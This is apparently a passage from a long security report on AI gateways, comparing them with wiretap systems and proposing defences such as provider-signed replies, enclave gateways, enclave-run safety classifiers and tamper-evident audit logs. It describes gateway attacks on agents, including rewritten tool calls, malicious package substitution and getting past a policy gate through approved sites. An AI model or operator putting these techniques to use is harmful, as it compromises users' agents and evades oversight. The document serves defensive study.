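The wiretap order is arguably the most accountable of the four legal measures, because a judge has considered one person's case and that person will usually learn of it. The British notice is arguably the least accountable, even though a judge reviews it, because it can change the security of a whole service while users still believe the company's old description. The ChatGPT order was far more open, but it covered many more people than the lawsuit was about.

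Anthropic promised to use its 30 days of logged Fable 5 traffic only for safety. An operator can hold its own staff to such a promise, but a court can still demand the logs for a divorce, a copyright suit or a criminal trial.

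## Whether the wiretap record applies to AI gateways

The history of wiretapping supports an argument against building interception functions into the systems that AI agents use. It runs as follows:

1. Outsiders and insiders have captured interception functions built into telephone networks.
2. Features of those functions contributed to the captures, so careless operators are not the whole explanation.
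3. AI gateways share those features.
4. The capture of a gateway would do at least as much harm as the capture of a wiretap system.
5. The available safeguards leave too much of the risk in place.
6. Companies and governments should therefore not build such functions, or should build them only under strict limits.

### The general case against built-in access

In 2015 the director of the FBI and the British prime minister wanted technology companies to keep a way for the authorities to read encrypted data. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts opposed the idea. Many of them had studied a similar plan in 1997, when the US government was promoting an encryption chip with a government master key. Their paper, *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), argued that "exceptional access" for the police would cause three general problems.

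Giving the police access to encrypted messages would undo recent improvements in security. Many services now use forward secrecy, which means they delete each encryption key right after use so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Police access would require someone to keep a long-lasting spare key, and anyone who stole it could read every message it had ever covered.

Exceptional access would also make software more complicated, and complicated software has more flaws. Investigators would use the feature in secret, which would make it harder to test.

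Finally, the spare keys would attract attackers. Engineers normally protect very valuable keys by storing them offline or splitting them among several people, but keys protected this way take too long to use if the police need data quickly.

Abelson and colleagues apply this analysis to systems that provide readable text as well as to encrypted ones, so much of it also applies to gateways. They point out that if the police want to look back over a year of data, all of that data is at risk. A company that keeps a year of its agents' prompts puts those prompts at risk in the same way.

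### Law enforcement's reply

Senator Patrick Leahy raised the experts' report at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2015), two days after an early version came out. Sally Yates, the deputy attorney general, replied that the government wanted companies to keep some ability to answer court orders and did not want special access. She said many companies already had that ability for their own reasons, such as selling advertisements or scanning for malicious software, and still used strong encryption. James Comey, the FBI director, doubted that the technical problem was too hard and thought nobody had given it "an honest, hard look".

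In their written testimony, *Going Dark*, Yates and Comey (2015) added that they were not asking for wider surveillance powers, only for companies to be able to carry out orders under the existing ones. According to Preneel's lecture slides, *The ongoing crypto wars*, Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, argued in 2018 that people who can develop driverless cars should be able to design devices that are both secure and accessible under a court order. His argument is a reason to keep looking for a safe design, but it does not show that one exists.

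The most detailed of these answers is the Manhattan District Attorney's Office's *Smartphone Encryption and Public Safety* (2015). Until late 2014, Apple could extract data from locked iPhones when it received a warrant. The office wanted Congress to require the makers of phone operating systems to keep that ability. It knew of no security breach that the old arrangement had caused. A thief who learned Apple's method would still need the phone, and the government would hold no keys. The office conceded that a phone nobody else can unlock removes the risk that an insider or hacker might steal the unlocking method, but it asked Apple and Google to estimate how large that risk was. This was a fair request, because *Keys under doormats* gives examples of failure but no failure rate.

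The office's answer helps much less with gateways, because an intruder can attack a gateway from anywhere and read all its customers' traffic, while a thief who needs each phone in hand can get only one person's data at a time. The office said that decrypting data in transit "presents unique risks", such as eavesdropping on live communications, and took no position on it. *Chinese Hackers Used U.S. Government-Mandated Wiretap Systems* (Tuccille, 2024) quotes a 2019 working group of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that made the same distinction. The group was willing to discuss access to data stored on phones, but thought that access to data in motion would create "a massive target" for criminals and foreign spies.

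Yates's answer applies much better to gateways. A company that runs a gateway to manage keys and bills already handles readable traffic, just as an email company does when it scans for malicious software. Refusing to add a function for the police would still leave the company able to read that traffic.

### Few cases, but worrying tests

The first premise is true by definition if "capture" includes every court-ordered tap, so the term should cover only hijacks and insider abuse. Athens was clearly a hijack, and North Macedonia was clearly insider abuse. Salt Typhoon may also have been a hijack, but the intruders at the FBI, and reportedly those at Google, got surveillance records rather than live calls.

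That is a short list for several decades of wiretapping in many countries. Abelson and colleagues themselves refer to "a small but troubling number of cases". One of their examples is also weaker than they suggest. They write that insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, but the official findings mainly concern call records rather than wiretaps. A defender of wiretap systems could fairly say that most taps harm nobody except their lawful targets.

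Security tests give some evidence that does not depend on counting victims. According to Abelson and colleagues, the National Security Agency tested telephone switches that complied with government wiretap requirements and found security problems in every one submitted to it. In 2010 an IBM researcher showed that a Cisco design for intercepting internet traffic, based on ETSI's standards, was insecure. Several European carriers had already installed insecure versions. The agency's result suggests that the known cases were not freak accidents, but it cannot be used to estimate the chance of capture because Abelson and colleagues do not give the number of switches tested or the severity of the problems.

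### Design flaws and careless operators

Carelessness explains much of Salt Typhoon's success. CyberScoop quotes an FBI official who said that hackers still mostly get in through basic weaknesses, and that the bureau largely did not see advanced tools in this campaign. SC Media's *Salt Typhoon threat against US persists, FBI official says* identifies the official as Michael Machtinger, a deputy assistant director for cyber intelligence. Nextgov/FCW reported that many of the breached systems also lacked proper logging. If the carriers had followed ordinary good practice, the hackers might never have reached the wiretap equipment.

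Experts drew different lessons from this. Crystal Morin, a security strategist and former Air Force intelligence analyst, told Nextgov that CALEA had left carriers exposed because it set no minimum security standards. On her account, better rules could fix much of the problem. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thought hostile states would naturally keep targeting and breaking into wiretap systems.

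The two explanations are largely compatible, because carelessness makes a break-in more likely and the system's design affects what intruders can do once inside. Without a built-in tapping function, intruders would have to find their own way to listen. The campaign had reached around 80 providers in the United States and abroad by December 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW. When that many companies have weak defences, it is unrealistic to build a dangerous function and rely on every operator to be careful.

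More careful staff might have stopped Salt Typhoon and might have noticed the Athens taps sooner. They would not have stopped the abuse in North Macedonia, because the security service that ran the equipment committed the abuse. The cause there was a design that let one agency tap calls without anyone else's help. The second premise is therefore strong for insider abuse, fairly strong for Athens, and weak for Salt Typhoon.

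### Features that gateways share with wiretap systems

| Feature | Wiretap systems | AI gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Readable traffic at one point | Yes, unless the callers encrypt it | Yes, unless the operator confines it to an attested enclave |
| An idle function that nobody watches | In Athens | Less likely, because gateways are in constant use |
| Concealment from the person affected | Required by law | Users cannot detect reading, but the operator is usually free to tell them |
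| Poor records of use | In several cases | Depends on the operator |
| A store worth stealing | Lists of targets | Provider keys and any saved prompts |

The resemblance is real but incomplete, and four differences affect how much the wiretap record can predict.

Many gateways are optional, whereas telephone subscribers could not avoid CALEA. But employees may have no choice about using a gateway, and customers who do have a choice leave only if they learn that something is wrong. Leaving also does not recover data that someone has already copied.

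Most gateways also handle traffic for ordinary purposes, so their operators use them every day and have a commercial reason to maintain them, whereas the tapping function in Athens sat idle. If a company already needs a gateway to manage its keys, checking requests for leaked passwords as they pass adds little to what an intruder could see, but saving every request for a year adds far more. The wiretap record is a better argument against additions like that storage than against gateways themselves.

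No law requires most gateways to exist or to provide interception, so operators can redesign a gateway to read less, or remove it, without breaking a wiretap law. But those gateways also lack the protections a wiretap law can provide, such as CALEA's controls on starting a tap.

The fourth difference is that gateways can change what an agent does, which the next premise has to take into account.

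*Keys under doormats* contains an argument in favour of some gateways. Many companies keep copies of the keys to their employees' encrypted laptops so a fraud investigator can open a suspect's machine. Abelson and colleagues accept that this works tolerably well within one company or a well-regulated industry in a single country, but they object to extending it to a worldwide mix of technologies, services and legal systems. An employer's gateway for its own agents is quite similar to the laptop arrangement, while a gateway run by a reseller with customers in dozens of countries is closer to what they reject.

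### How much harm a captured gateway could do

It would be hard to do as much harm through an AI gateway as through some wiretaps. A foreign power that listens to a prime minister's calls may learn about military plans or negotiations, while most attackers of AI gateways have so far wanted free computing power. A spy would learn little from a gateway that handles only a student's homework.

A gateway can also issue false instructions. Abelson and colleagues described a version of this danger in encrypted messaging, where modern systems often use the same temporary key to keep a message secret and to prove that nobody has altered it. A third party who gets that key can forge messages that seem to come from the original sender, whereas an ordinary AI gateway can forge a tool call without stealing any key.

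"Keys Under Doormats" compares guaranteed police access to a rule that every aircraft must be controllable from the ground. Such a system could help in a hijacking, but it would be so complex and dangerous that nobody takes the idea seriously. The comparison fits an AI gateway that can rewrite commands more closely than it fits a telephone tap, which cannot steer anything. It does not fit a gateway that can only stop an agent.

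The damage also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If it can only read files on a test machine, a forged command might do little harm. If it can deploy software or make payments without approval, the harm could exceed that of most wiretaps. The fourth premise is therefore true of gateways for powerful agents that run unattended, but not of every gateway.

### One large gateway or ten small ones

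The number of people who depend on a single gateway also matters. Suppose one gateway serves 1,000 customers and has a 2% chance of being captured each year. The alternative is ten gateways that serve 100 customers each, and each of these has a 5% chance a year because smaller operators have less money for security.

The large gateway exposes an average of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 customers a year. The ten small ones expose 10 × 0.05 × 100 = 50. If the small gateways fail independently, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Spreading customers across small gateways therefore exposes more customers on average, and does so more often, but leaves almost no chance that all of them are exposed in the same year.

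Now suppose that the ten operators use the same software, and that a flaw in it has some yearly chance, *s*, of letting an attacker capture all ten together. If this risk comes on top of the existing 5%, the average number of customers exposed is

1,000 × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.05].

| | One gateway | Ten, independent | Ten, *s* = 1% | Ten, *s* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average customers exposed per year | 20 | 50 | 59.5 | 69 |
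| Chance of any capture | 2% | 40% | 41% | 41% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 customers | 2% | Almost nil | 1% | 2% |
| Average harm, if harm grows with the square of the customers exposed | 20,000 | 7,250 | 17,200 | 27,100 |

With a 2% shared flaw, the ten gateways are just as likely as the single one to expose every customer, and they expose more than three times as many customers on average. If the shared flaw is counted as part of each small gateway's 5% instead of added to it, the average stays at 50 customers exposed and the chance of any capture falls to about 28%, but the chance of exposing every customer is still 2%.

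The last row treats one huge loss as worse than many small ones, assuming that exposing 1,000 customers at once does 100 times as much harm as exposing 100. That could happen if security firms could not help everyone in time, or if a thief could combine information from competing companies. Under this assumption, ten independent gateways do much less harm than one, despite their worse average. A 1% chance of the shared flaw removes most of that advantage, and a chance of about 1.3% removes all of it.

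These numbers are invented, and changing them could change the result. The large gateway offers attackers ten times the reward for one break-in, so they may try harder to get into it. If its risk rose from 2% to 5%, it would lose its advantage in average exposure. A shared flaw also rarely affects every user of a program. For example, only customers who installed the poisoned LiteLLM releases during a short period were at risk.

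But sharing software is common, as the wide use of LiteLLM shows. Telephone networks have a similar problem. The security researcher Nicholas Weaver, whom Tuccille quotes, pointed out in 2015 that a switch sold in the United States must be able to tap calls, and that manufacturers sell much the same switches elsewhere. As a result, virtually every phone switch in the world has a wiretap function. A shared law can have a similar effect, because ten operators in one country may all have to obey the same kind of order.

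Customers may also concentrate on one large gateway out of self-interest. In the example, each customer's yearly risk is 2% with the large gateway and 5% with a small one, so a company considering only its own risk would choose the large one. If every company did so, a single loss could hit them all at once.

### Safeguards that wiretap systems did not have

The wiretap record is poor evidence for the fifth premise, that the available safeguards leave too much risk. The safeguards in the worst cases were so bad that their failure does not show that well-designed ones would fail too. Vodafone had no list of approved taps, Russia prohibited logging on its interception equipment, and North Macedonia's parliament barely inspected the security service.

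Gateways can also use some protections that would defeat the purpose of a wiretap. An employer can tell its staff what the gateway records and when somebody has read their prompts, and it can give up the ability to read most messages.

Another advantage is that access to gateway logs can sometimes wait. The police often need a suspect's messages quickly, which is why Abelson and colleagues thought it impractical to split the keys among several people. A company that looks at old logs only after an incident can usually wait for a second person to approve access. This advantage does not extend to live traffic, which a gateway has to process at once.

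Supporters of the premise can reply that people seldom adopt the best safeguards unless forced to. The telephone industry has had decades to secure its wiretap systems, yet the best practices and independent certification in the Senate's latest bill would be voluntary, according to *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Gateway operators face even fewer interception rules. Suppliers can also undermine an operator's precautions. In 2026, for example, intruders reached the FBI's surveillance data through a vendor's infrastructure, according to CPO Magazine.

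The fifth premise is probably true of many gateways as companies run them today, because their operators can read everything and customers have to trust them. It is much less certain for a gateway whose design prevents the operator from reading or changing most traffic.

### From the risks to a ban or to limits

Even if the first five premises are all true, the argument also needs the premise that the benefits of a gateway do not outweigh the remaining risk. Those five describe risks, and a risky system can still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. For example, a gateway that catches an attack spread over many accounts might prevent more damage than its own capture would cause.

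Claims about the benefits of interception deserve as much scrutiny as claims about its dangers. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of criminal wiretaps would be intelligible, and that all of them might become useless. Abelson and colleagues point out that this did not happen and that investigators later gained much better surveillance tools. But encryption now defeats hundreds of US taps a year, so the concern had some basis. Access to private data can also help innocent people. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office describes a murder case in which iPhone data showed that a suspect had not been involved.

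A complete ban on interception functions would be hard to apply to AI gateways. Ordinary gateways decrypt every request, so a strict ban would prohibit the gateways themselves as well as the monitoring. It would also not stop the provider from reading requests, which it must do to answer them.

The argument for strict limits is much stronger, especially for limits on storing requests and rewriting replies. It gets stronger when users cannot leave, because the controls on the operator are then their only protection.

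Abelson and colleagues asked anyone proposing exceptional access to publish concrete technical requirements first, so that others could look for weaknesses and hidden costs. Companies and legislatures that want to monitor agents through gateways could also publish their requirements first.

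## Technical limits on what a gateway operator can do

A gateway operator can promise not to read or change its customers' traffic, but the promise does not bind an intruder or a court. A technical limit is stronger because it takes an ability away from the operator, and therefore from anyone who gains the operator's access. The limits that are easiest to implement only reduce what the operator stores, while the hardest prevent it from reading requests at all.

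### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access they need. If a gateway uses a separate provider key for every customer, a thief who steals one key can misuse only one customer's account. If it also encrypts each customer's records under a different key, one leaked encryption key exposes only that customer's records.

By default, a gateway should keep no prompts or replies. Billing needs only the account, time, model and token count, and an engineer tracing a fault can turn on recording for one customer for a few hours. A thief or a court would then find little in storage. But the operator or an intruder could still copy live traffic, as the Dragos experiment showed.

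Operators should also remove functions they don't use rather than leave them switched off. The intruders at Vodafone Greece used tapping software that was on the company's exchanges even though the company had no use for it. A company that never writes custom safety checks for LiteLLM would be safer with a version that cannot run them.

A gateway's settings should be separate from its traffic, so that no request can change how the gateway works. LiteLLM had a flaw that exposed companies' provider keys because a request could make the gateway send them to a new destination. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, LiteLLM checked requests against a list of forbidden fields, but the list was incomplete and the check skipped nested fields. It is safer to accept only approved fields and to take destinations from a settings file that no request can change.

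### Three of five keyholders

Operators that must store content, for example to comply with regulation, can require a second employee to approve each request to open a record. But if only the gateway's software enforces this requirement, an administrator who controls the software can disable the rule. Threshold cryptography enforces it mathematically, by splitting the decryption key so that one employee's share isn't enough to open a record.

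A company can encrypt its stored prompts and divide the decryption key among five people, such as a security manager, a lawyer, a staff representative, an outside auditor and a customer's representative, so that any three of them, but no fewer, can open a record. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979.

In a toy version, the key is the number 7. The company picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and uses them to define a curve that equals 7 when *x* is 0:

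*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*².

The five people receive the curve's values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72, and the company destroys the formula. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this type, so the first three people can recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Many curves of this type pass through any two points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime, which leaves every possible key equally likely to someone with two shares.

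If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each share, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least three of the five is about 0.12%. The system also works when some people are absent. If each person is unreachable 10% of the time, fewer than three are available about 0.9% of the time, whereas a rule requiring all five would fail 41% of the time.

The thefts may not be independent, though. Five keyholders who report to the same manager offer little protection from that manager, as the Telecom Italia affair suggests, so it helps to choose people from different organisations. A court can also order all the keyholders in its jurisdiction to cooperate, and choosing them from different countries may help with that.

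Rebuilding the key creates another risk, because whoever assembles it could keep a copy and open everything later. Threshold decryption avoids this. Each keyholder uses their share of the key to calculate a partial result for one record, and software combines three partial results to open that record without assembling the key. The keyholders can agree to open one employee's session from Tuesday and refuse to open the rest of the week's sessions.

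All of this protects only stored content. A gateway that reads live traffic has each request in plain text before it encrypts the stored copy.

### Checks at the user's end

An agent's software can inspect replies before acting on them. This might stop some attacks by the gateway's operator, though it doesn't take away any of the operator's abilities. Liu and colleagues tested three such defences in their 2026 router study.

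A policy gate blocks commands that download files from unapproved sites or install unapproved packages. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that the gate stopped every attack in the main test and wrongly blocked about 1% of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time by hosting the malicious file on an approved site. Anomaly screening, which scores each tool call for suspicious features, caught most of the plain attacks but only about half of the disguised ones. A log of requests and replies blocked nothing, though it could help an investigator afterwards.

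The gate did much better here than the similar list of approved domains and packages that Fu and colleagues tested, which blocked less than half of the malicious calls. The difference probably comes from the attacks. Liu and colleagues used a script to generate attacks of the kinds the gate was built to stop, while Fu and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for a wider range of purposes.

These defences can only check whether a command looks dangerous. A malicious gateway can replace one ordinary-looking line of code with another, so the agent needs to verify that the command came from the model.

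### Replies signed by the provider

A digital signature can show where a command came from. The provider signs each reply with a private key that the gateway does not have, and the agent's side verifies it with the matching public key. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests one such system, called sign-c.

A program on the provider's side first reduces the reply to a standard form. It keeps the tool calls in order, with their names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. It ignores details such as spacing and the order of fields, which honest gateways often change. It then signs

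*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩,

where *s* identifies the session, *t* is the turn in the conversation, *q* is the request and *c* contains the tool calls and stopping reason. κ converts each to the standard form, and *H* is a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes whenever its input does. A small program beside the agent recalculates *b* from what it sent and received. If the result does not match the signature, it discards the reply before the agent can act. It also signs outgoing requests, so the provider's side can detect changes to those.

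A dishonest gateway operator could strip the signature and claim that the provider does not sign its replies. The program beside the agent must therefore already have the provider's public key and a record that this provider signs. It can get both directly from the provider, or they can be included when the user installs the program. If the gateway's operator also supplies the program, the user has to verify the program some other way.

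| What the gateway does | What the agent's side notices |
|---|---|
| Changes, adds or removes a tool call | The signature does not match |
| Strips the signature | A required signature is missing |
| Sends an old reply again | The session or turn is wrong |
| Uses a provider whose key the agent's side does not have on file | The key does not match |
| Refuses to pass on the request | The request fails |
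| Rewrites the explanation around a tool call | Nothing |
| Reads or copies the request | Nothing |

Luo and colleagues replayed 411 altered coding replies, and sign-c rejected all of them. In a separate test on general agent tasks, it accepted all 694 genuine replies. It added about 3 milliseconds to a request, while the model took nearly 18 seconds. But the tests for false alarms covered only reordered fields and changes in spacing on one popular gateway. Many gateways also translate between different providers' formats, which could cause sign-c to reject genuine replies.

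An agent may act on the beginning of a streamed reply before the end arrives, in which case a signature over the whole reply would come too late. *AEX* (2026) describes signed records for streamed replies that let the recipient detect whether someone has inserted, deleted or reordered pieces, or cut the reply short.

Signing does not hide the request, because the gateway reads the request before the provider has anything to sign. If the request contains a password, the gateway can copy the password and still deliver a genuine reply. Sign-c can optionally encrypt the body of each message, leaving only routing details, such as the model's name, readable. That would solve the problem, but like the signature, it needs the provider's cooperation. Liu and colleagues proposed a similar signature and found no major provider that offered one.

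A valid signature also does not guarantee the quality of a reply. If a provider secretly weakened its own model, as Anthropic planned to do with Fable 5, it would sign the weaker replies too. Sign-c may also fail to detect some rerouting, because it apparently leaves the model's name out of the signed data. A gateway might therefore be able to substitute a cheaper model from the same provider. The signature that Liu and colleagues propose would include the name.

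### How AEGIS keeps the operator out

Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS, a gateway that hides requests from its operator without any help from the provider. The part that handles readable traffic runs inside an attested enclave, which even someone with full control of the computer cannot look into. Logins, billing and the choice of provider account stay outside the enclave, on the operator's ordinary computer, called the host.

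A request passes through AEGIS as follows:

1. Before first use, the client gets the enclave's source code, which the operator has published and entered in a public log. The client reads the code, or has a coding agent review it, and then builds the program from it. The same code always produces the same program, so the client can calculate its measurement, a hash of the exact software that should be in the enclave.
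2. At the start of a session, a small program on the client's machine sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns a statement signed by the hardware. It contains the measurement, the random number and a fingerprint of the certificate for their encrypted connection. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old statement, and the fingerprint prevents it from inserting itself into the connection.
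3. The client's program checks all of this and sends the request only if everything matches.
4. The enclave decrypts the request and asks the host which account to use. The host replies with the account's credential and the name of an approved destination. It cannot supply a network address.
5. The enclave looks up the name in a list of addresses built into its own program. If the name is not there, the request fails.
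6. The enclave forwards the request unchanged, returns the reply unchanged, and tells the host only such things as the token count, the status and the time taken.

If the operator adds a destination or changes a line of the enclave's code, the measurement changes and the client's program sends nothing. This check must happen before the client sends any text. Xie and colleagues point out that some earlier enclave gateways let clients verify the software only after sending their text, when a dishonest operator could already have copied it.

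### Test results and cost

In tests, four attacks worked on an ordinary gateway: rewriting a command, replacing a software package with a similarly named malicious one, waiting for a trigger before attacking, and collecting secrets. All four failed against AEGIS because they need readable traffic. A recording of the traffic crossing the host during a live session contained only encrypted data. AEGIS also completed all 300 requests in a test with three real services.

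The researchers then used a program that analyzes security protocols to look for attacks in a simplified model of the system. It found none while all the checks were in place. When they removed the checks one at a time, each removal made an attack possible.

AEGIS added about 6 milliseconds to a small request, while a model call takes about a second. The same relay software without an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds of the delay. AEGIS added more delay to large requests, up to 183 milliseconds for one of 4 megabytes.

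The code that handles readable traffic is only 851 lines, which makes a careful review realistic. Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in it and asked Codex and Claude Code to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The result is encouraging but limited, because a malicious programmer would hide a flaw more carefully. Clients also have to trust the toolkit and basic system software that this code runs on.

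### What AEGIS leaves to the operator

The measurement proves which code is running, but not that the code is safe. If reviewers miss a back door in the published source, the enclave will run the back door.

The host still chooses the provider account, can refuse service, and sees the size and timing of every message. Models send their replies a token at a time, and earlier research reconstructed text from only the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces. A gateway's operator is particularly well placed to do this because it sees every connection and can practise on its own requests. The enclave could disguise the sizes with padding, but the prototype does not.

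The design's threat model excludes attacks on the hardware. Researchers have broken other enclaves by measuring side effects of a processor's work, so a government with physical access to the machine might succeed where an ordinary operator would fail. The provider also still receives the request in readable form, so AEGIS would not have stopped the intruders at the companies behind OpenRouter.

The host can still reroute requests among approved destinations. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) limits this by having the client attach a contract to each request. The contract lists the acceptable providers and models, which one to try first, and which failures justify using another. The operator has its own signed policy, and the enclave permits only what both the contract and the policy allow.

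A client might require provider A and permit provider B only if A times out. A gateway that goes straight to B breaks the contract, even though B is on the list. The enclave can switch providers only before any of the reply has reached the client, so a reply cannot combine answers from two providers. Afterwards, the enclave signs a record of every attempt, the successful route and the expected charge. The prototype completed 30 live requests, each with a single route, so the live test did not test switching. The signed record also shows which provider answered and which model the enclave requested, but it cannot prove that the provider ran that model.

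### Monitoring traffic that the operator cannot read

A gateway that cannot read traffic also cannot inspect it for attacks or leaked passwords. *FuseFSS* (2026), which describes a method for running a model on two servers while keeping the prompt private, acknowledges that such methods could make misuse harder to detect. It suggests identity checks, request limits and inspection of the final output. Those measures would help against crude abuse but might miss an attack in which each reply looks harmless.

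Another solution is to run the safety classifier inside the enclave. The classifier reads the traffic there, and only its verdict comes out. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* makes the case for this approach, arguing that safety filters built into the process might prevent misuse without anyone collecting and reading users' chats. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.)

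*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, presents a working prototype. Suppose an AI company wants to know whether any of a customer's agents are seeking help with biological weapons. The company encrypts the customer's logs so that only the enclave can read them. Both parties sign a plan that specifies the classifier, its instructions and the permitted output. The enclave first checks that the question falls within the published monitoring policy. An open-weight model then reads the logs, and a simple program releases a yes or no. The enclave can examine many conversations together, so it can also find harm spread over several requests.

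Whoever writes the classifier's rules decides what it looks for, and the same software could look for political opinions as easily as for weapons. With an ordinary monitor, the customer would never know that the operator had changed the rules. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes that every change of scope require new signatures from both the monitor and the monitored party. This would stop an operator, or a government secretly pressuring it, from widening the search without the monitored party's consent. But a large provider could tell a small customer to sign or lose service, and an employer could sign for staff who had no say.

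A yes-or-no answer limits how much each search can reveal, but twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish more than a million possibilities (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A plan therefore also has to limit the number of searches. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes an appeals process for wrong verdicts, in which the flagged party gives the enclave more context or suggests a further question. A public record of the appeals would expose anyone who kept resubmitting slightly altered evidence until the verdict changed.

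Using an open-weight model lets both sides inspect it, but it also lets an attacker practise on an identical copy until a trick works. A reader of the post suggested keeping the model private, though its makers could then use false alarms to smuggle out information. To address this, the reader proposed using five models from auditors in five countries and releasing a verdict only if three agree, an arrangement similar to the five keyholders.

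Attestation can prove that a safety check ran, but not that its result was correct. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to show users that a developer ran a promised filter. In *KNOX* (2026), a secure enclave signs a record of which AI judge was used, its input, the rule it applied and its output. Outsiders still have to test the judge to find out how often it is wrong.

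A bare verdict also gives too little information for some investigations, such as identifying the victims of the 2025 spying campaign. One solution is to combine the two methods, so that the enclave flags a session and three of the five keyholders then decide whether to open it. People could then read only a few flagged sessions instead of everything.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's essay rejected the whole approach, arguing that monitoring that protects privacy is only a short step from monitoring that destroys it, and that someone would take that step. The objection has some force, because a legislature that sees a working classifier in every enclave may demand new rules for it. The objection is weaker for a gateway that already reads everything, because moving the classifier into an enclave would reduce what the operator can see.

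### Apple's and OpenAI's private systems

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, goes further than AEGIS by running the AI model itself in a protected environment. As Xie and colleagues describe it, the user's device verifies the software against published programs and a public log before sending a prompt. No outside provider then needs to read the request. But users can choose only among the models that Apple hosts, and reviewers have to examine a whole system for running models, far more than 851 lines of code.

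OpenAI is now testing something similar for businesses. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot with a small group of customers. Prompts and replies are unencrypted only inside isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify, and the design is meant to prevent OpenAI from reading them.

The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already introduced Private Safety Processing, an automated system for detecting misuse while protecting customer data. OpenAI offers it with zero data retention, so its staff can complete safety reviews without seeing the content. Under the enterprise safeguards Anthropic announced in September, the data instead stays in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys,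 and automated warnings go straight to the customer. This protects the customer from snooping by Anthropic staff, but a warning sent only to the customer is little use if the customer is the attacker.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali's talk about OpenAI's work in this area, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are awkward because any change to the protected software also changes its measurement. Customers could review every new version, but this may delay urgent security fixes. If they let the provider approve new versions instead, the provider regains much of the control the enclave was supposed to take away.

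## Audit records and outside oversight

A provider that approves its own software updates could slip in a harmful one, and its customers would need some way to find out. They would also need a way to detect misuse of any other ability a gateway's operator keeps, such as opening stored prompts or cancelling an agent's key. An audit produces evidence of how the operator used these abilities that someone else can check. The operator's own log isn't enough if the operator alone writes and stores it, because it could delete an entry and an outsider who later inspected the log couldn't tell.

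### What to record

To decide whether someone used a gateway properly, an auditor has to compare what they did with what they had permission to do. The record therefore has to include:

- who acted, meaning a particular person or program and not a shared account;
- on whose authority, such as a named approver, a court order or a written policy;
- which user, agent or session they targeted;
- what they read, copied, blocked, rewrote or rerouted;
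- every change to the gateway's rules, software and list of administrators, including changes to the logging.

Changes to rules and to logging both matter. One new instruction to a classifier can send thousands of sessions to human reviewers, and an intruder may start by turning off the logging, as the Athens intruders did.

The European Union's AI Act requires much less than this. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result.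 Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for systems like these.

An ordinary gateway is not in itself a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. A company whose agent screens job applicants might keep the logs required by Article 12 at its gateway, but that article covers how the AI system behaves. It doesn't specifically require a record of which administrator read the applicants' files, or a log that reveals tampering.

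### A log that reveals tampering

A tamper-evident log is a record built so that later changes or deletions can be detected. The simplest kind is a chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on that entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint.

Suppose a log shows that an administrator opened stored sessions 12, 47, 30 and 85. In a toy version, the software computes each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the session number and keeping the last two digits. To hide having read session 47, the administrator later changes the second entry to 48.

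| Entry | Session opened | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 47, changed to 48 | 31 | 32 |
| 3 | 30 | 47 | 54 |
| 4 | 85 | 14 | 63 |

Every fingerprint from the second entry onwards is different. An auditor who wrote down the original final fingerprint, 14, will notice that the log now ends in 63. With this toy rule, the administrator could escape detection by also changing the third entry to 23, which brings its fingerprint back to 47. Real logs use hash functions for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

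The chain protects the records only if someone outside the operator's organization keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint, known as the head. Otherwise, the operator can change an entry and recalculate the fingerprints from that point on without being detected.

### One entry in a million

To check a single entry in a long chain, an auditor may have to recalculate many fingerprints. Checking is quicker if the fingerprints are arranged in a tree. The software computes a fingerprint for each entry, then a new fingerprint from each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until only one is left, which becomes the head.

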